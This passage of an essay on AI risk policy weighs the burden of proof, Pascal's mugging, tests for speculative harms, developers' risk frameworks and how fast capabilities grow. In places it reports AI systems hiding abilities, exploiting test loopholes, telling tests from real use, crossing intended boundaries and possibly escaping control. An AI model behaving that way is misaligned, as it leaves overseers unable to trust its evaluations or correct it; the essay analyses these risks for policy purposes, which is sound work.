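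Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defines an intervention as extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, falls on people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, but they point to the American government's attempts to limit encryption, which officials feared would help criminals communicate in secret. The government controlled exports, proposed guaranteed access to encrypted communications for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

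Price and Narayanan and Kapoor use the same rule, although they seem to disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Both place it on the side whose mistakes would do more damage. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares a hospital with a court. An emergency department examines many people with harmless chest pain so as not to miss a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict an innocent one. Price would investigate AI as a hospital investigates chest pain, while Narayanan and Kapoor would require evidence against a developer as a court does against a defendant.

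Price can be right, and so can Narayanan and Kapoor, as long as they are talking about different actions. A doctor needs very little evidence to order a heart test, but much more to operate. Price's article is mostly about examining risks, which is like ordering the test. Its one recommendation is that people who work on the immediate and the distant risks of AI should work together. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks, require developers to be open about powerful systems, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers, all of which is compatible with requiring little evidence before examining a danger.

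The real conflict is over whether restriction works. Suppose that somebody accepts a 5% chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000, and that a restriction costs 20. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the risk that it must remove:

$$e>\frac{C}{pL}=\frac{20}{0.05\times 1{,}000}=40\%$$

Narayanan and Kapoor think $e$ may be below zero for many restrictions. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that if only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, thousands of products will depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' own staff would have the access needed for serious safety research. Defenders would have worse tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while determined attackers would build their own tools anyway.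 People who rely on the restriction would be unprepared when somebody leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction makes catastrophe more likely, then a higher probability of catastrophe doesn't strengthen the case for restriction. Even someone certain that disaster was coming should oppose a measure that made it more likely. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with anyone who moves directly from Price's slogan to a ban, and their disagreement doesn't depend on whether the danger sounds strange.

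Their case is strongest for misuse, where the danger comes from terrorists or criminals who would ignore the law. In the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that limiting who can build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligent system, and that spreading it widely might help such a system to escape control. So whether restriction makes things better or worse depends on which danger is real. Suppose there is a chance $p$ that AI will be hard to control, in which case restriction prevents 400 of the 1,000 in damage. Otherwise AI is a normal technology, and restriction does an extra 10 of harm by concentrating the industry. Restriction then pays when

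$$400p>20+10(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>7.3\%$$

Without the extra harm, the threshold would be 5%. The extra harm would have to be much larger to rule out restriction for somebody who thinks loss of control is fairly likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it is.

The objection about responsibility also looks different for loss of control. A company whose chatbot helps a terrorist can fairly blame the terrorist, but a company that trains a system that escapes its control is directly responsible, so rules that restrict the company restrict the right people. The people whom the system might harm could also complain that they never agreed to the risk, and that the belief that the system is safe is just as open to reasonable doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably repeat Sunstein's objection that this gives anyone who is worried a veto over every new technology.

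The claim that restriction backfires is also a forecast, as a reader of the earlier essay noticed, and the burden of proof can't replace evidence for it. The encryption case supports the claim, but Narayanan and Kapoor also mention nuclear weapons, where decades of treaties and inspections were enormously expensive but at least partly enforceable. They explain the difference by saying that bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no ingredient that is as hard to do without. They regard export controls on advanced chips as a modest measure that might delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. The value of that delay depends on what people would do with the time.

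### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many critics share Schneier and Sanders's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make this argument in *AI and the falling sky* (2024), published in a medical ethics journal. They retell a Buddhist story in which a ripe fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They argue that calamities get more weight than they deserve because they attract headlines, while problems such as unfair access to AI's benefits get too little. They add that the companies and wealthy donors behind many of the warnings have their own interests and don't represent humanity as a whole. Even so, they conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside these other concerns.

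Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about present harms such as bias, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Everyone then rated the dangers and benefits of AI.

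The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms rose by 0.18 in the first experiment, when they should have fallen if the distraction objection were right about individuals. The second experiment came closest to supporting the objection. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the number of tests, that result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall. Whichever headlines they had read, participants generally thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

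Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias. But Hoes and Gilardi asked for ratings, and a person can rate both dangers highly, while a minister has to divide limited time between them. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines just after people had read them, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and the choice of which experts to consult. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

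The evidence about institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. For example, it notes that in 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from AI but signed several about present harms. It also cites Grunewald (2023), who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as concern about extinction grew. Both points show that attention to the two kinds of harm can grow together, but the distraction argument depends on how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction, which neither point establishes.

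Even if the distraction is real, it isn't evidence against the danger. It belongs in the threshold formula as part of $C$. If a regulator moves five of her 100 staff from checking hiring software to studying loss of control, $C$ includes whatever those five would have achieved. That could be too much to give up, or very little, depending on how good they were at checking hiring software and whether anyone else can do it.

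Some measures address both present harms and unfamiliar risks. Requiring companies to report serious accidents would help whether the next one involved a biased benefits system or an agent that broke into somebody's network. Other measures involve a trade-off between the two. Banning the open release of powerful models might make them easier to control, but it would also put more of the industry in the hands of a few firms, and the people who worry most about present harms often consider that concentration one of those harms.

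## How plausible a risk must be before it counts

The larger a possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a precaution. If the loss has no limit, even the tiniest probability can justify spending, so anyone could make a case for public money by inventing a big enough catastrophe. Suppose a man tells a minister that her department's new payroll software will kill everyone on Earth unless she sends him £1,000. If she values each of eight billion lives at £1 million, paying him is worthwhile as long as the chance that he is right exceeds 1 in 8 trillion. She can't honestly claim to be sure enough to put the chance below that, so by this reasoning she should pay him.

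She should still throw the letter away. One way to justify this is a plausibility threshold, the minimum support a possible harm needs before it may affect a decision. It is hard to find a threshold that excludes the letter but not warnings like the one about ozone.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God. A believer gains eternal bliss if God exists and loses only some time and pleasure if he doesn't. Any probability $p$ above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, is still infinite:

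$$p\times\infty-\text{a finite cost}=\infty$$

The best-known answer to Pascal's wager is the many-gods reply. Other religions also promise bliss to their believers and torment to everyone else. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds a God of Atheism, who hides to test people's scepticism and tortures anyone who believes in a god. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward and some chance of an infinite punishment, so the wager no longer favours Christianity.

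Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, showed that a similar problem arises without infinite rewards. He took the name from Yudkowsky. In his story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting that much, but a far smaller chance of getting 2,000 times the value. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

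$$\frac{1}{10^{16}}\times 10^{18}-1=99$$

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The mugger's target should have kept to his first thought, that bigger promises are less believable. If his credence fell tenfold every time the mugger added a zero, the expected value of the offer would never rise. Some fall is reasonable, because a liar can add a zero as easily as leave it out. But it is hard to show that credence must always fall that fast, and if it falls more slowly, a big enough promise would still make the offer worth accepting.

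Pascal could also have given a version of the many-gods reply, that a different wizard might reward people who refuse muggers. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if such possibilities always cancelled exactly. If refusing were only 1% less likely than paying to bring the reward, the difference in probability would be 1 in a quintillion. At these stakes that is worth one happy day, the same as the wallet, so paying would have the higher expected value if the mugger offered ten times as many happy days.

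### Whether to ignore tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This advice is partly a response to the St Petersburg game, in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is £2 if that takes one toss, £4 if it takes two, £8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds £1 to the expected value, and the game has no maximum length, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who went by expected value alone would pay everything she owned to play, even though she would have a 50% chance of winning only £2. If she ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 1,000, only games of up to nine tosses count, and the expected value is £9.

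The rule of ignoring any result below a set probability needs some repair. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from minus 1 to some large number. If the top prize is $1,000, there are 1,002 equally likely results, each with a chance below 1 in 1,000. Someone who ignored every result that unlikely would think the game worthless, although the average prize is about $500 and the worst result is losing a dollar. One possible repair is to ignore only the most extreme results at each end, up to a fixed total probability.

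Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other problems with ignoring improbable events, including one that resembles the problem with approving AI systems one at a time. A factory manager who ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000 will worry about a 1 in 5,000 chance of an explosion this year, but not if she considers the same risk month by month, when it is about 1 in 60,000. She then has no reason to care whether the monthly chance is 1 in 60,000 or 1 in 60 million, or whether an explosion would kill three people or the whole town. Anyone could dismiss AI risk the same way, because even a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is only about 1 in 500,000 on any given day.

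Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states a version for disasters, in which a tiny chance of a large enough disaster is worse than a smaller disaster for certain, however bad the smaller one is. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting the view has even stranger consequences than accepting it. For example, if we reject it, the ranking of a person's options may depend on distant events she can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

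Another consequence is that people must turn down trades that look obviously good. Most people would rather face one certain death than a 99% chance of ten deaths, and would prefer that to a 98% chance of a hundred. If each step multiplies the deaths by ten and the probability by 0.99, the probability falls below one in a million after 1,375 steps. Someone who keeps the same preference at every step must prefer one certain death to this tiny chance of an unimaginable number of deaths. Someone who stops must think, at some step, that a slightly lower probability makes up for ten times as many deaths. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the first position reckless and the second timid, and find serious problems with both.

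With eight billion people alive, these steps can't continue past the ninth, when the probability is still 91%, so the argument matters most to those who also count the vast number of people who might live later. There may also be a middle position. According to a *Summary* of his paper against anti-fanaticism, the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics would do better to leave some of these choices unranked than to insist that the modest good is always better.

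A government can avoid most of this dispute by considering where a small number came from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. A lottery ticket's one in a million chance of winning is the first kind, because anyone can count the tickets. A one in a million credence in the payroll catastrophe is the second kind, and nobody could say why it shouldn't be one in a trillion. The minister can ignore the second kind and still insure her buildings against rare floods. She must still decide how low a credence must be for her to ignore it, and any exact cutoff will be somewhat arbitrary.

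Another reason to distrust speculative proposals is what *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one she has overestimated. The less she knows about the options, the larger her errors will be, and the more she will overestimate the one she picks.

### Whether AI risk belongs with the mugger

The medians from the tournament on existential risk, 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are far higher than the odds that Pascal's mugger is telling the truth. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason about 1% chances all the time, such as the chance that somebody has coeliac disease. Its writer asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was within ten years, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer thinks those are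 too high and would pick about 1% if forced to choose.

This reply, which Price also gives, is incomplete, because a probability estimate can be high without any basis. If the mugger had told Pascal that there was a 10% chance he was a wizard, Pascal should not have believed him. Narayanan and Kapoor think the figures for AI are little better founded. AI as Normal Technology describes forecasters speculating that an AI system might lower the Earth's temperature because computers run faster in the cold, or might leave people alone because it prefers resources in space.

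But someone would reach a Pascalian number only if she were extremely sure that Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to their view that the figures are worthless, in which case she treats the danger as nil, and a 10% chance to the experts' figure of 3%. Her credence is then 0.3%. To get down to one in a billion this way, she would need to be 99.999997% sure that the experts' figure was worthless. Unlike the mugger, the people who worry about AI have also given arguments and experiments that she can examine.

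A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, who works in AI safety, suggested that the risk itself may not be tiny but that one person's chance of influencing it is. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns this idea into a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to the minute chance that an everyday act will change humanity's future.

If 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction from 3% to 2.9%, each of them reduces it by about 1 in 10 million on average, which saves 800 lives in expectation. One voter's chance of deciding a national election is also tiny, yet people don't usually dismiss voting as a Pascal's mugging. The combined effect of the 10,000 people is large enough to discuss sensibly. Buying a pint is different because nobody can say whether it makes extinction more or less likely. AI safety work could have the same problem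 if nobody knew whether it helped, so its supporters need evidence that it does.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A very small estimate can mislead in the other direction, by making a danger look more remote than it is, which is why Price wanted expert sceptics to allow for being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate applies only if the report's argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the argument's being sound. Then

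$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula multiplies these to give one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report's argument.

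Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues look for errors in three places:

- In the theory: Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
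- In the model, which applies a theory to a particular case: the designers of the 1954 hydrogen bomb misjudged its lithium.
- In the calculation: NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put this risk below 2 in a billion per year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

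The argument for the collider's safety turned out to have a flaw, although its conclusion held up. The argument relied on the fact that natural collisions, many of them more violent, had never destroyed the Earth. But if they had, nobody would be alive to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it using the time at which the Earth formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

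The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far greater than the estimate itself. Mangano's published work with Steven Giddings gave no figure but made a better argument in three parts. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would vanish almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that lodged harmlessly in the Earth. If it neither vanished nor kept its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can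 still see. If each part had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues still weren't satisfied. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths meant the risk had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be bold to assume it was that low without further argument.

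That seems too pessimistic. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't evidence of danger. The chance of disaster given a flaw should be close to what a well-informed person would have believed without the argument. A physicist might reasonably have put that well below 0.15%, though reasonable people will disagree about the number. The collider has run safely since then, but this can't show which estimate was right, because everyone in the dispute thought disaster very unlikely.

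The formula matters less for AI, since most published estimates are far above one in a billion. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10%. But the formula does affect anyone who claims to be nearly certain that catastrophe will or won't happen. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 5% if it were. She should then put the overall risk at about 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any allowance for error is a guess, because a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is itself wrong.

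### Two tests that need no exact probability

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. They replied that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to lead to disaster. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has turned this kind of comparison into a general method.

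Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studies what he calls mere possibility arguments. In the negative form, someone argues against an action because it could lead to a bad result. These arguments are sometimes right. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly finished pistol at his own head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "it could be loaded" is a good reason to stop, even if nobody has any reason to think it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit, since doing almost anything, or not doing it, could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

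Hansson proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is to look for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and matters at least as much. Tiny drug-carrying devices could prove toxic after years of use, but they could also cure diseases better than existing treatments, so the bare possibility of harm isn't enough to stop research on them. The second, the test of alternative causes, is to check whether the bad result would be just as plausible without the action. Critics warned that nanotechnology would create a "nano divide" between those who had it and those who didn't. Almost any useful technology could create such a divide, including whatever people funded instead, so it is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

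The payroll letter fails both tests. Paying the man is at least as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, and the world could just as easily end under the old payroll software. Failing a test shows only that this argument against the action doesn't work, and the action may still be a bad idea for other reasons.

The tests can be harder to apply than these examples suggest, because someone has to judge which of two possibilities is more plausible. Hansson's later method, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), adds a scientific check of the arguments. It also gives more weight to possible harms that are novel, are unlimited in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. Its last step is to look for a course of action people could defend in retrospect.

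In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, Shue (2015), a philosopher who writes about climate change, argues that people should act promptly on a danger, without waiting for an exact probability, when it meets three conditions. The possible losses must be massive. They must also be likely enough to matter, because scientists understand the mechanism well and can see its preconditions accumulating. And prevention must not cost too much.

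Shue calls the second condition his "anti-paranoia requirement". *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* gives the example of all the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame. This would be a disaster, but nobody knows of a mechanism that could cause it. The 1974 warning about CFCs met the condition because chemists could measure the reactions and the gases were building up in the air. Replacing most spray cans was also cheap. Grey goo does not meet the condition because nobody knows how to build the self-replicating machine it would require.

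Shue presents his conditions as sufficient for a duty to act, not as necessary, so a danger that fails one of them may still deserve research or a cheap precaution. If the conditions were necessary, the test would favour dangers that scientists understand. The Antarctic ozone hole would have failed the test in 1984 because nobody yet knew its mechanism.

### How developers and regulators choose which risks to track

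AI companies and regulators can't test for everything, so they need working rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the company revised it in April 2025, set five criteria for a capability to receive its full system of tests and safeguards:

- Plausible: somebody can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the danger.
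- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: people couldn't already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could undo it.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself qualified. The first criterion resembles Shue's demand for a mechanism but is weaker, because people may be able to describe a path before anyone understands it well. The second could exclude an unfamiliar risk because nobody has invented a test for it. OpenAI partly dealt with this through a second list of subjects for further research, which included AI systems that copy themselves, hide their abilities or undermine safeguards. The last criterion could exclude slow harms. If millions of people gradually came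 to depend on AI companions and lost touch with their friends, there might be no single severe event and no clearly irreversible harm.

Google DeepMind uses a different rule. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) want to prepare for severe harms before they look likely. But they prioritize risks when they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones to future research. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work, which they consider plausible by 2030. They defer new dangers from superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals will drift over time.

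Putting off work on a risk is safe only if there will be time to return to it. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Developers could then test their safety methods on each new generation of AI systems and discover mistaken assumptions before the next.

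Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this does not limit speed. If AI starts doing AI research, the inputs could grow much faster. If a deferred danger is three steps of progress away, researchers have six years to prepare when each step takes two years, but six months when each takes two months. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI could then do more of the safety work, which would help only if people could trust it. The rule could also fail without any jump in general capability. A system that gets slightly better at many things might become able to hide its aims from its testers.

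The DeepMind paper also leaves out structural risks, which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together and which no single developer could prevent. This is sensible because addressing such risks often requires new norms or institutions, but it means somebody else has to deal with them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies less on a fixed filter. Developers who sign up to its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. But under the EU's AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the code could miss harm that thousands of ordinary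 models cause together. Developers also do most of the searching themselves, and they have little reason to look hard for dangers that would delay their own products.

### Three warnings put to the tests

These rules differ most clearly when applied to the same two warnings, loss of control and gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that states and companies look after people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of their influence over them. This can happen without anyone planning it, because each employer or ministry that replaces a person may have sensible reasons for doing so.

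The third warning is that the hum of data centres will shake the Earth's crust until the continents crack. Nobody believes it, and it is here only for comparison.

| | Loss of control | Gradual disempowerment | Cracking continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effect equally plausible? | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Equally plausible without AI? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Mechanism well understood? | In part | In part | No |
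| Preconditions accumulating? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable prevention? | Some measures | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 criteria | Partly covered | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| DeepMind's 2025 approach | Covered up to a point | Out of scope | Excluded |
| EU code | Named | Only if a developer identifies it | Excluded |

The continents warning fails Hansson's tests. The vibrations could just as easily prevent earthquakes by releasing strain gently, and they are not new, since trains and washing machines also vibrate. The preconditions are accumulating as companies keep building data centres, and prevention would be cheap, because operators could put their fans on rubber mounts. But there is no known mechanism. The Moon's pull already raises and lowers the solid ground by tens of centimetres, with far more force than any fan, without destroying the continents. An engineer could check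 this in an afternoon. Her calculation might contain an error, but that possibility gives no more reason to expect harm from the vibrations than benefit.

Loss of control does much better on these tests, though the result depends on the proposed response. AI might also save humanity from another disaster, such as a pandemic. Under the test of alternative effects, that is a serious objection to banning advanced AI but a poor objection to testing systems for unintended aims, because testing would give up few of the benefits. The result of the test of alternative causes also depends on the proposal. If a single company stopped development, its rivals might build the same systems, and loss of control could be almost as likely as before. An agreement that bound all of them would avoid this problem.

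Reasonable people can disagree about whether loss of control meets Shue's second condition. Researchers have seen training produce unintended aims, and have seen agents cross boundaries that their developers meant them to respect. Companies are also giving AI systems more ability and access. But nobody has seen a system hide a lasting aim from capable testers and then pursue it by gaining power that people couldn't take back. Someone who requires evidence for every step will say that the mechanism isn't well understood yet. Others may think it is enough that the early steps have occurred and that nobody has found a reason the later ones can't follow. Shue doesn't say how complete the understanding must be. On the stricter reading, his argument doesn't create a duty to act, but it doesn't justify ignoring the danger either.

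Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge. People could lose influence without AI, for instance if wealth became more concentrated, and a warning based only on this would fail in the same way as the "nano divide". The risk specific to AI is that machines might replace people in nearly every role, so that those who lost one job would have no other to move to. But cheap AI could also plausibly increase ordinary people's influence by giving them the kind of legal and political advice that only rich people can afford now.

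The best evidence for the mechanism comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Their governments rely less on taxing citizens, and political scientists have often found that they are also less accountable to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison supports one step in the argument, but it doesn't show that AI would have the same effect on democracies with strong institutions.

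The cost of prevention is also unclear. A rule keeping people in jobs that machines do better could be very expensive, and countries without the rule would gain an advantage. Measuring the problem would cost far less. Statisticians could track how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, and how many official decisions people still make. OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable would exclude gradual disempowerment mainly because tests of a single model can't detect it, but a finance ministry could start collecting these figures this year.

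## Acting early or waiting when capabilities change quickly

A finance ministry that began tracking gradual disempowerment this year would need several more years of data to see a trend, and AI would keep changing in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. If officials act too early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to a serious danger.

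The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The law came into force in August 2024, and many of its duties took effect later.

Evidence about AI is also hard to collect, partly because developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

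### How much changes in two years

If a measure doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{24/d}$ over a two-year rule-making process. For doubling times of seven and four months, that gives

$$2^{24/7}\approx 11\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{24/4}=64$$

Both doubling times come from estimates of what METR calls the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. The usual figure is for 50% reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

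Later estimates give shorter doubling times. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months and has reached about one working week. At that rate it would grow about 100-fold in two years. Even if it doubled every four months, it would grow from a week's work to more than a year's work in the same period.

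There are good reasons to be careful with that extrapolation. At its 50% horizon, a system fails half the time. METR measures this horizon mostly on software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of the November update. The update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

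In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's graph would predict.

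METR also estimated from Anthropic's internal data that, from August to October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR warned that its index also covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. So progress on those tasks is very fast, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to other work.

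Task length also doesn't measure danger, so a 64-fold increase in task length doesn't make AI 64 times as dangerous. Moving a company's payroll records to a new database might take a programmer a month and threaten nobody, while typing in a stolen password takes seconds and can cause harm.

Fast growth can shorten the time between a warning and the danger. Suppose the first clear sign of trouble appears when AI can complete tasks of a certain length, and serious danger begins at 30 times that length. That is about five doublings, which take 34 months at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. A government that needs two years to make a law would finish ten months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

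### When waiting beats acting now

In the earlier comparison, the government had only one chance to choose between restricting a technology, at a cost of 20, and risking a loss of 1,000. Now suppose it believes there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and it can wait and decide again later.

Restricting now costs 20. If the government waits and the technology is safe, it pays nothing. If the technology is dangerous, there is a probability $w$ that a usable warning arrives in time, in which case the government restricts the technology then and pays 20. Otherwise it loses 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is

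$$0.05\,[\,20w+1{,}000(1-w)\,]=50-49w$$

which is below 20 only if $w$ is above about 61%.

That condition is hard to meet, because somebody has to notice the warning, officials have to believe it, and the restriction has to take effect before the damage. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, $w$ is only 51%, and the government should act now.

The calculation assumes that a restriction removes the danger completely, costs the same later as now, and stays in place once imposed. It also assumes that safe technologies never set off a warning. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

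| Change | Chance of a timely warning above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| The danger has a 3% chance of being real | 34% |
| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | 82% |
| Restricting later costs 200, because people have come to depend on the technology | 75% |
| Half of safe technologies also set off a warning, and the government restricts them | 81% |
| Restriction removes only 70% of the danger | 44% |
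| Restriction removes only 40% of the danger | Any chance at all |

Someone should act early if she thinks that restrictions on AI work well and that people will soon depend on AI too much to give it up. If she thinks restrictions work badly, she should wait, even if she expects little warning.

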